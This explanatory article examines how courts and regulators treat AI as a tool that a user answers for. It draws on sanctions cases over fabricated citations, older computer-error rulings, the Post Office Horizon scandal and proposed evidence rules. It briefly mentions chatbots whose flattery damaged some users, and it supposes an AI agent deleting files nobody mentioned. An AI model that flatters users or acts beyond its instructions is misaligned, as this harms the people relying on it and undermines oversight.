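# Treating AI as just another tool: how institutions do it and where it fails

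## What it means to treat AI as a tool

The tool framing treats an artificial intelligence (AI) system, for purposes of rules and blame, as equipment that a person uses. Courts, professions and regulators had rules for office equipment long before AI arrived, and most of them have applied those rules to it. Under this framing, a lawyer is responsible for a letter that an AI system wrote, just as she is for one she typed, dictated or let a word processor correct. The framing lets institutions decide who pays or loses a licence when something goes wrong, without first settling what AI is.

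In February 2026, a US federal appeals court treated AI as just another tool when it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the court concluded that the lawyer, who alone had signed the brief, had used AI to draft a substantial part of it, if not all, and had not checked the text. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote in the order that "the same sanctions rules apply" to the new technology. The court would probably have imposed a smaller fine if the lawyer had been candid about using AI. It did not consider whether the company behind the software had sold a defective product. The court had earlier proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the result, but it dropped the idea after many commenters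 replied that lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information.

Drafting software of this kind runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text to generate text in response to text. Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, such as a made-up quotation from a judge, an error usually called hallucination. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or changing files. The developer builds the system, the deployer offers or runs it in a business, and the user gives it instructions. When a lawyer types a request into a drafting product, she is the user, the firm that sells the product is the deployer, and the laboratory that trained the underlying model is the developer. A company that trains a model and has its own staff use it is the developer, deployer and user.

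### A description and a rule

"AI is a tool" can be a description, meaning that an AI system has no will of its own. It can also be a rule of attribution, meaning that some human is responsible for whatever the system does. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or statement as that of a particular person or company. The rule doesn't follow from the description, though people often assume it does. A storm has no will of its own, and nobody is responsible for the damage it causes. An employer may have to pay for damage caused by a delivery driver, even though the driver has a will of his own. So someone could believe that AI systems have something like intentions and still want a human to be responsible for everything they do. A person who is certain that they are mere machinery could still not know which human is responsible.

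Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defends the description of AI as a tool. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the writer Yuval Harari, who told a television interviewer that AI is an agent and not a tool because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, and she holds that current machines can do none of this. She rejects talk of human-AI "collaboration" on the same ground, since collaborators need a similar status, including a similar capacity to bear responsibility. She calls her own view the "human-at-the-helm" thesis, in which a person uses the tool to reach an outcome that the person chose.

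Margaryan also describes AI as an advanced tool that *should* remain firmly under human control, which nobody needs to say about a hammer. If people have to work to keep control, they can also lose it, and whether a given user has it is a factual question that depends on the product and the circumstances. Margaryan partly concedes this near the end, where she warns that people risk becoming dependent on the tools and the logic built into them, and losing autonomy as a result.

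### Five assumptions

When used to decide who is responsible, the tool framing usually depends on five assumptions. *Fletcher* was an easy case because all five held.

1. **The user directs the tool and answers for the result.** The lawyer wanted a brief, had the software draft it and signed what came out.
2. **The user can check the result.** Nearly every invented quotation carried a citation to a real case, and anyone who opened the case could see that the words were missing.
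3. **The purpose is fixed, and someone can assess it in advance.** Everybody in a courthouse knows what a reply brief is for. Many regulators lean on this assumption when they classify a product by its intended purpose, the use for which its maker supplies it.
4. **The output is inert.** It has no effect until a person freely decides to act on it. The draft did nothing to the court until the lawyer filed it.
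5. **Every act traces to someone's intention.** The lawyer may not have meant to cite false quotations, but she did mean to file the brief.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump under the skin can direct it but has no way to check the answer. A chatbot that calculates a person's taxes in the morning and discusses her divorce with her at night has no single purpose to assess. Text can influence a reader's judgment, so the decision to act on it is less free than the word "inert" suggests. An AI agent told to tidy a folder may delete files that nobody mentioned.

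Even *Fletcher* suggests that checking is a weak point in treating AI as a tool. Elrod observed that hallucinations become harder to guard against as models grow more sophisticated and their output looks more truthful. Early offenders cited cases that did not exist, which a reader could spot quickly. Now the error is often a false quotation from a real case, and a lawyer has to read the case to catch it.

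### The standard argument

The reasoning that leads from the tool to its user can be set out in premises. A legal person here means a human, or a body such as a company, that can hold legal rights and duties.

1. An AI system is not a legal person.
2. Only legal persons can be responsible in law.
3. The user directs the tool and can check what it produces.
4. Therefore the user is fully responsible for what it produces.

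The premises about legal persons are hard to dispute under current law, though some scholars would like to change it. They also establish less than people tend to think. They rule out the machine as the responsible party, but they do not strictly establish that any person is responsible, because a harm can occur for which no person meets the conditions for blame or liability. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. Even if some person is responsible, only the premise about directing and checking supports the conclusion that it is the user.

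*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, starts from the same premise but identifies more people who may be responsible. It sets out how existing law deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published the final text on 7 July 2026. Courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. As the law firm Freshfields describes the premise, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so the law has to allocate responsibility among those with legal personality.

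The user is only one of the parties who may be liable when AI causes harm. Professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it where a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms that they could not foresee. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a developer or deployer of a system that acts autonomously could be liable for harm unless it was unforeseeable. That exception could leave a responsibility gap, at least where the user was not careless either. The statement can at most persuade the courts, since it does not bind them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out about the draft. Still, it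 shows that competent lawyers can accept both premises about legal persons without concluding that the user is responsible for everything.

The word "fully" in the conclusion needs separate support, because others may share responsibility even when the user directed the system and could have checked it. Similarly, a speeding driver and the maker of faulty brakes can both be liable for one crash. If the seller of the drafting software in *Fletcher* had promised verified quotations, the lawyer would still have deserved her fine, but she might also have had a claim against the seller.

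### The case for the framing

If the law treated AI systems as agents with responsibilities of their own rather than as tools, a business whose chatbot misled a customer could blame the chatbot, which has no money and no licence to lose. Margaryan, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, argues that when people describe power to act as passing from individuals to machines, it is really passing to whoever designs and controls the machines. Talk of artificial agents can obscure the role of those people, which the tool framing makes clear.

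The framing also assigns responsibility to someone who can prevent the harm. A lawyer who signs a brief can check 16 quotations with modest effort, while the model's developer will normally never see the brief. Responsibility gives the lawyer a reason to check, but such incentives do not always work, and Elrod also recorded that invented citations were becoming a greater problem in the courts. Still, a rule that let lawyers blame the software would be unlikely to make them more careful.

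Treating AI as a tool also reduces the need for new law. A duty not to mislead a court covers text from any source, so judges can enforce it the day a new product appears. Legislatures would need years to agree on special rules for AI, and might define AI badly. The UK taskforce showed the same confidence in general duties when it concluded that English law can already resolve most AI disputes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They point out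 that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies whether or not anyone uses AI. The aviation industry, for example, has had to hold AI to existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. They expect market forces to provide much of the incentive to control AI, reasoning that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they expect safety regulation to fill the gaps.

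Their idea of control differs from the one in the standard argument. A system in which a person must approve every AI decision, they argue, loses most of the benefit of automation. The reviewer then becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins the market. They put more faith in other methods:

- audits before release and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that brings in a person when the system departs from expected behaviour
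- circuit breakers that stop a system once it crosses a safety threshold
- least privilege, a principle from computer security under which a system gets access only to what its task requires.

Developers and deployers can arrange this, but an ordinary user can do very little of it, so Narayanan and Kapoor give "deployers and developers" the primary responsibility for mitigating accidents. This is a claim about preventing accidents, not about who is liable for them. The best-known defenders of AI as a tool therefore still call it a tool and insist that people stay in charge, without holding the user responsible for everything.

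Narayanan and Kapoor do not want the law to stand still either. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that "normal" never meant predictable. The spread of AI companions, and the damage that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. They write that policymakers should therefore prepare to react quickly and not rely on "the false comfort of prediction". That advice fits poorly with the assumption that someone can assess a product's purpose in advance. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply that disputes their wider forecast, suggests that their essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

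### How comparisons steer policy

"Tool" is one of 55 comparisons for AI that Matthijs Maas collected from expert, political and public debate in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He noted what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. Calling AI a tool implies that people have no special relation to it and directs attention to reliability and engineering. Calling it a product suggests product safety rules and ordinary procurement. Calling it a legal entity suggests giving it partial legal personhood for practical reasons, such as settling who is liable.

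Institutions prefer to compare AI to a tool, but the public has not settled on that comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a representative sample of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and analysed 11,790 valid answers. Tools were the most common comparison, but with only 10 per cent of answers, followed by brains with about 10 per cent, search engines with 9 and assistants with 8. Even if search engines, computers and libraries are counted as tools, the total is below a third. Over those months, comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer, while comparisons with assistants, teachers and friends became more common. The researchers' measure of human-likeness in the answers rose by 34 per cent. This matters for the assumption about checking, because a person who thinks of the system as a capable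 assistant will probably check its work about as often as she would check an assistant's.

Maas finds that comparisons affect what engineers build, what scholars study and what reaches the political agenda, well before a case reaches a judge. In one of his examples, Soviet philosophers of the 1950s rejected the analogy between humans and machines, and Soviet science came to regard computers solely as "tools to think with". By his account, research there shifted from thinking machines to managing large systems.

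Judges are especially prone to reason this way, because familiar categories come to mind first and extending an old rule is easier than reconsidering its purpose. A lot of money can depend on the category. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users supply. Maas explains that if a chatbot resembles a search engine, its maker might claim some of that protection. If the chatbot's answers count as new content, the maker could be an "information content provider" and legally responsible for them. Maas thinks a metaphor can only be more or less suitable for a purpose, so he does not consider either comparison simply wrong.

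A comparison can influence people's views, but the views they already hold limit its effect. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still favoured law and order, though a smaller one than in the first.

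A comparison may do more harm through what it leaves out than through what it suggests. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* discusses Maas's concern that calling AI a "product" can divert attention from risks that arise during development and from injuries to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms. Calling AI a "tool" has much the same effect, since it directs attention to the moment of use, after the developer has made most of the important choices.

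Writing a new legal definition of AI may not solve the problem, because definitions go out of date. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as though the technology would not change. The court decided *Fletcher* under a duty that does not refer to any technology, so it had no definition to update.

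## How the law treated office computers before AI

Courts had been applying older law to computers for about half a century before offices began using language models. When a computer got a bill or an insurance policy wrong, judges held the business that ran it responsible, much as if a clerk had made the mistake. When a business offered a printout as evidence, judges usually presumed it was accurate unless the other side could show that it wasn't. Both rules treat the computer as ordinary office equipment, and each is sensible enough alone. They work badly together when the business relying on the printout also holds the only evidence that the computer was wrong.

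### The computer's error is its owner's error

Several early cases concerned Ford Motor Credit, which lent people money to buy cars. Its computer listed a Georgia customer named Hitchcock as behind on her payments, apparently because the accounting department had failed to enter some of them. When an agent came to take the car, she showed him two money order receipts and a copy of a cashier's cheque. He told his superiors, who ordered him to take it anyway. Chandler (1977), in *Computer Transactions*, recounts that in 1967 the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld an award of exemplary damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The court concluded that the evidence supported the jury's finding that the company had no justification for relying on its printouts.

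Two years later the same lender lost in Kentucky, in *Ford Motor Credit v. Swarens*. It had again repossessed a car because of a mistaken computer record, and it offered its trust in the computer as an excuse. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld punitive damages, writing that trust in a computer's infallibility was "hardly a defense" when the chance to avoid the error had been so apparent and so repeated. According to Chandler, a business that takes no reasonable precautions to check its computer's information may be liable for negligence, and one that acts despite knowing the information may be wrong also risks punitive damages.

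An insurer tried a more ambitious excuse in the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972). Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, what had happened. Dame collected the cheque from the post office at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. The office entered the cheque in its computer as usual, and the computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

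State Farm posted the notice on 10 October, four days after an adjuster and a claims superintendent learned of the accident. It waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he had no cover.

Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only if it gives the right up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that it had met neither condition. The department that issued policies had learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and nobody could remove it, and the computer's processes made the reinstatement unavoidable. The court rejected both arguments. A company is responsible for what all its departments know, and several employees knew of the accident. Judge Alfred Murrah also wrote that when a computer fails to think as a person would, "it is man's fault". State Farm could have avoided the reinstatement, since it conceded that the payment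 would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident.

Probably nobody at State Farm meant to insure a crash that had already happened. The claims staff knew about the crash but did not issue the policy, and the policy staff entered the payment without knowing about it. The court combined the claims staff's knowledge with the policy staff's action and treated the result as the company's own decision. The assumption that every act traces to someone's intention was therefore partly a legal construction even in 1972. But Murrah based it on a factual claim, that a computer operates only on the information and directions its human programmers supply, and he could trace the mistake to two facts that Dame had left out. No programmer writes the directions for a particular sentence from a language model, so a judge today would need a different reason to reach the same result.

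Owners were not liable for every computer failure. In 1973 the same appeals court excused a bank whose newly installed computer had broken down, causing it to miss the deadline for returning two cheques. A statute excused delays in emergencies, and the bank had worked diligently to process the cheques by other means and repair the computer. Chandler infers that a bank that made no such effort would have been liable.

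Public bodies also had to take care when using computers. The US Internal Revenue Service kept some New Jersey taxpayers' 1973 refunds to cover debts from 1971, many of which did not exist. Taxpayers who wrote to ask about this received a second computer-generated notice confirming the first. One of them sued and won in 1975, according to *Introduction*, a survey of computer law (Bigelow, 1977). The court said that a computer "can also make errors at high speed" and that anyone who uses one to keep accounts must have suitable controls.

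### The gas company's computer

The most demanding ruling of the period came from a dispute over gas bills. Columbia Gas of Ohio served about 140,000 customers around Toledo and billed them by a computer in Columbus, about 140 miles away. When nobody had read a meter, the computer estimated the bill, usually too low. One woman received about five estimated bills of roughly $12 each and then a bill for more than $197. Customers who fell behind got a shut-off notice from the computer. A few days later a company collector came and turned off the gas, often without telling anyone in the house.

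The company issued between 120,000 and 140,000 of these notices a year and cut off about 6,000 customers. It sent them to people who were keeping to an agreed payment plan, along with a second notice to ignore the first. It also cut off some people who had paid in full. When a father of seven called to say he had paid, an employee replied, "Tough. Pay the bill again." The temperature in his house fell to 45 degrees Fahrenheit before the gas came back on.

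In *Palmer v. Columbia Gas Company of Ohio* (1972), Judge Don Young of the Northern District of Ohio found that the company had "relied uncritically upon its computer" and on clerks who were far from infallible. He held that its procedure for shutting off gas violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes something from a person. He reasoned that the guarantee applied to the private company because an Ohio statute allowed its employees to enter private property to disconnect the gas.

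In *Palmer v. Columbia Gas of Ohio, Inc.* (1973), the Sixth Circuit affirmed Young's order. Before turning off the gas, the company now had to send certified mail or have a collector speak to an adult in the household. If the customer disputed the bill with the office within 24 hours, someone ranked office manager or higher had to investigate and explain the company's position before the company could do anything further.

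Lawyers soon summarised the case as establishing a right to human review. Bigelow wrote that the violation was the failure to have a person review the computer's notice, and Chandler wrote that customers were entitled to human intervention "at a minimum". The opinions, however, depend more on proper notice and a chance to be heard. A collector was already involved before the gas was shut off. He could grant extra time, but he had no duty to speak to anybody and usually didn't, so he gave customers little protection. The order added a person with both the authority and the duty to find out whether the computer was right.

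*Palmer* had little influence as a precedent. In 1974 the US Supreme Court held in another case that a private utility's decision to cut off a customer does not normally count as action by the state, and in 1975 the Sixth Circuit limited its due process ruling in *Palmer* to the facts of that case.

### The presumption that the computer is right

Hitchcock had receipts to prove that the computer was wrong. The law of evidence made things much harder for people without such records.

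American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true, because the person who made it is not there to answer questions. Courts made an exception for merchants' account books because a large firm could not realistically prove a debt if it had to call every employee involved to testify, and because books that a business relies on every day are probably accurate.

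*Computer Data and Reliability* (Peritz, 1986) describes how courts admitted computer printouts under the same hearsay exception as other business records. Before the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, some courts demanded additional proof about the computer system. Afterwards, federal courts admitted a printout on the same terms as a ledger, and the objecting party had to persuade the judge or jury that it proved nothing. Appeals courts almost never overturned a decision to admit one.

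Peritz, a law professor who had worked as a programmer and systems engineer, thought the comparison with ledgers no longer held. The opposing party can search a leather-bound book for changed entries, but a printout combines extracts from many files, and someone can alter the data or the program without leaving a trace. Examining the system is expensive, and the opposing party is often an individual facing a large firm or government agency whose staff know the machine well.

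He wanted anyone offering a printout as evidence to prove first that the system was reliable, as a handbook for federal judges already recommended in complex cases. He expected this to cost little, because the parties would still agree to admit undisputed records, and in most other cases the expense would move from the objector to the computer's owner.

One of his examples of unreliable output was *Swarens*, in which a lender had to pay punitive damages because of a mistaken record. If the lender had instead sued a customer in federal court in the 1980s for the payments the record showed as missing, it could probably have introduced the same record as evidence, and the customer would have had to discredit it.

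*Judd v. Citibank*, decided by the Civil Court of the City of New York in 1980, shows the problem on a small scale. Dorothy Judd sued for $800 taken from her account in two cash machine withdrawals, both in the early afternoon on working days. Her employer stated in a letter that she was at work both times, and she testified that she had never lent her card or revealed her code to anyone. Citibank presented printouts, which a branch manager explained. He also testified that nobody, including the bank's employees, could retrieve a customer's code from the computer.

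In Judd's lawsuit against her bank, Judge John Marmarellis asked "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" He observed that nobody could cross-examine the computer printout, and that the branch manager was not an expert in computer systems and had himself described malfunctions in this one. In 1977, a national commission had recommended that the bank bear the burden of proof in such lawsuits. Marmarellis cited the recommendation with approval but did not apply it. But he refused to let a machine's record impose a burden that a credible witness could never meet. Judd recovered her $800, according to Wein (1992) in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*.

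Judd's best evidence, the employer's letter, came from outside the bank's system. On a weekend she might have had only her word.

Wein also describes a bank customer named Stagg, who deposited $608 at an automatic teller on 4 January and did not notice that his receipt was dated 4 March. In April he received an overdraft notice and asked the bank to correct its mistake. The bank accused him of felony theft, and he spent two days in jail. He received $50,000 in a settlement after the misdated receipt was discovered.

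### Horizon

In Britain, the Post Office trusted its computer records over the subpostmasters who ran its branches. The branches kept their accounts in Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of taking the money or falsifying the books. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The total is approximate, since Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives a similar figure for prosecutions. Horizon had not been working properly, and in May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions in bulk by statute.

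English law once guarded against this risk directly. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer record out of a criminal trial unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping the requirement, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then relied instead on the common law, under which, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a computer is presumed to have been operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

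The prosecution still had to prove theft or fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but it no longer had to prove that Horizon was reliable unless the defendant first produced some evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could not inspect the software, and the Post Office and Fujitsu were the ones in a position to know its faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, pointed out in evidence to the ministry that subpostmasters were unable to rebut the presumption and prove their innocence. Hitchcock had her receipts and Judd had her letter, but a subpostmaster kept the branch's accounts in the system she was disputing. The average number of convictions a year had risen more than sixfold, which was a good reason to suspect the software, but the rise was hard to notice because each court saw one defendant at a time.

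According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit. Section 69 had not been a demanding test, and in 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for the reliability of a shop's tills. If the Post Office was prepared to withhold evidence, it could probably have found someone to vouch for Horizon. But that person would have had to answer questions under oath, giving the defence a chance to ask about known faults, whereas under the presumption the defence had to find the faults first.

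Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that courts have stretched the presumption too far. He says it properly applies only to classes of instrument that courts already accept as generally trustworthy, and that even these are now mostly controlled by software. He adds that it was never meant to admit every form of electronic evidence, and that computer scientists have no accepted presumption that all software is reliable.

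Reform has been slow, and in late 2026 the presumption still appears to be the law in England and Wales. The ministry's call for evidence opened in January 2025 and has closed. One idea was to distinguish text messages and social media posts from evidence that software itself generates. PROBabLE Futures wants to require prosecutors and software developers to prove that a system is reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent change, partly because a bug in the court service's own software had made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

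### Proposed Rule 707

US rule-makers have considered requiring a party that offers certain machine output as evidence to show that it is reliable. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the standard for expert witnesses by showing that the conclusion rested on sufficient data and came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Law360 gives the example of a digital analysis of whether two works are substantially similar in a copyright dispute. A draft of the rule exempted basic scientific instruments.

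The proposal resembles what Peritz wanted in 1986 but covers much less. A bookkeeper who reads out an account balance is not giving an expert opinion, so most business records would probably stay outside the rule, and a Horizon shortfall might have fallen outside it too. The rule would have more effect on AI systems that make judgments, such as whether two voices match.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is correct. The Horizon records, for example, could be genuine and still wrong. But an October 2025 memo for the rule-makers warned that repealing the rule could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

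Rule 707 is still a proposal. Public comment closed in February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called it overly broad. In June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules declined to recommend it and sent it back for revision and further study, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. The evidence committee planned a small conference on the draft for that autumn.

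### The electronic agent

By the 1990s, computers were also making transactions unattended. Wein argued in 1992 that some of these systems were becoming less like tools and more like employees. If an employee injures a pedestrian with the company's truck, both the employee and the employer may be liable, but nobody would call the truck liable. He wanted the law to treat such systems as "legal agents" with duties of their own. He conceded that it was still easy to hold the owner responsible, and he compared this reasoning with Roman law, under which a master answered for damage by a slave because the slave was his property.

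The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute completed in 1999 and since adopted by nearly every US state, treats computer programs as tools. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

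An electronic agent has no legal standing of its own, despite the name. In the official comment, which explains the text to courts, the drafters call a program that a person employs "a tool of that person". They reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". The principle goes further than *Bockhorst*, where the court could point to an agent who had left out two facts. Under the Act, a contract made by a company's program can bind the company even if nobody there made a mistake.

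The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. But they thought it conceivable that, within the useful life of the Act, programs would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and even devising new instructions for themselves. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of these abilities. The drafters did not indicate whether the person who used such a program would still be responsible for everything it did.

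## Lawyers and judges: whoever signs answers for the output

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act left open whether people are responsible for everything their autonomous programs do. American courts have been much firmer with lawyers who use language models. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for every citation in it, however the citation got there. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but she said nobody had used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the cases came from. It removed the citations and the arguments built on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their filings whether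 or not they use AI.

The assumption that the user answers for the result should hold better for lawyers than for almost anyone else. They have the training and databases to check a citation, they can lose their licences, and an opponent usually reads what they file.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign each filing in a federal civil case. By signing, that person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge who finds the certification false can fine the signer or make them pay the other side's costs. Many state courts have similar rules.

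Lawyers also owe professional duties that a licensing body can enforce by suspending or disbarring them. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules that states adapt. One forbids false statements to a court. Another requires competence, which under the official comment has since 2012 included keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

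Clio, which sells software to law firms, argues in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that the duty to verify covers AI "for the same reason it applies to a typist or a junior associate".

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the response with ChatGPT, which supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

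Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had compiled. One of these, "Varghese", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's complaint that an airline had kept him off an overbooked flight. It cited several other decisions that did not exist.

In his June 2023 sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel placed ChatGPT among the aids that lawyers already use. He wrote that good lawyers properly get help from junior lawyers, law students and "legal encyclopedias and databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis", and he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But he added that existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

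Schwartz had made a similar comparison, and it misled him. He testified that he looked for the full text of "Varghese", couldn't find it and cited it anyway, because he assumed that ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere" and that the case might be unpublished. That is a reasonable guess about a search engine. Before language models, a legal database could miss a case or return one that a higher court had since overruled, but it did not make up cases. Calling the software a tool made clear who was responsible but left Schwartz with the wrong idea of what he had to check.

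In *Mata*, Schwartz used ChatGPT but LoDuca signed the filing, and Castel sanctioned both of them and their firm. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years much as Schwartz had trusted the chatbot, and LoDuca's signature made him responsible for the output of a program he had not used. Courts therefore hold the signer responsible even if someone else used the tool, and they can hold other people responsible too.

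ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and required the lawyers to write to each judge named as an author in the six fake opinions. He imposed the penalty both for the invented cases and because he found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through conscious avoidance and false statements. He wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had come clean when Avianca first questioned the cases.

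### From Starr's certificate to Opinion 512

News of the fake cases had spread before Castel ruled. On 30 May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas began requiring every lawyer who appeared before him to file a certificate. It had to state either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing, or that a human had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr compared the software with a lawyer, rather than with a lawyer's aids as Castel did, and found it unfit for the job because it had not sworn an oath to uphold the law and represent clients.

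The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Starr's court and later decided *Fletcher*, dropped its plan for a similar certificate in June 2024. Some commenters had objected to treating AI as special. In *Proposed Change to L.R. 32.3 and Form 6* (Elefant, 2024), a lawyer told the court that singling out generative AI would create a "double standard". She thought disclosure would threaten the protection that keeps lawyers' preparatory work from their opponents, and that the court should require everyone to verify citations from any source. Another commenter, quoted in JD Supra's *Public Comments on Proposed 5th Circuit A.I. Rule*, said that lawyers could paste in an unrelated brief from the internet long before AI, and that nobody had needed a special rule to know this was wrong. A third asked, "How does one double-check Westlaw?", pointing out that Westlaw had added generative AI to one of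 its own products.

Starr's certificate depended on lawyers being able to check AI output against sources that did not use AI, but the companies that sell the traditional databases were already building AI into them.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour, supervision and reasonable fees, and adds no new ones. In places it treats AI as office equipment. For example, a firm that uses AI in its word processor to check grammar should count the cost as overhead and not bill the client for it.

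The committee said that how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found the summaries accurate. This is closer to how a factory checks a machine than to how a partner checks a junior's brief. In court filings, though, lawyers remain responsible for checking the citations themselves.

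*Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, by Browning and Brescia, collects ethics opinions for lawyers in Florida, Texas and New York City alongside the ABA's. Browning's own contribution is titled "Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do".

### Should lawyers have to disclose AI?

In June 2025, an advisory council proposed Rule 6(e) for the Commercial Division, New York's business court. The rule would let lawyers use generative AI without disclosing it, but anyone who filed a document would certify that it was accurate.

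Some judges in the same division set stricter rules of their own. *AI in New York Litigation*, by Pavlus, Berman and Downs, describes the procedures of Justices Nancy Bannon and Peter Weinmann, who required lawyers to name the AI tool, identify the passages it drafted and certify that a human had reviewed them. A bill pending in the state senate in January 2026 would have required an affidavit with every civil filing drafted with the help of generative AI.

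A statewide committee advised against Rule 6(e), mainly because it wanted one policy for all New York courts. Its reasoning appears in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). A ban would be hard to obey because software companies are building AI into ordinary programs, so people may use it without knowing. Different rules for different judges would be hard to follow and might discourage lawyers from using helpful products. The committee also saw no reason for a lawyer who has properly checked a filing to disclose how she drafted it.

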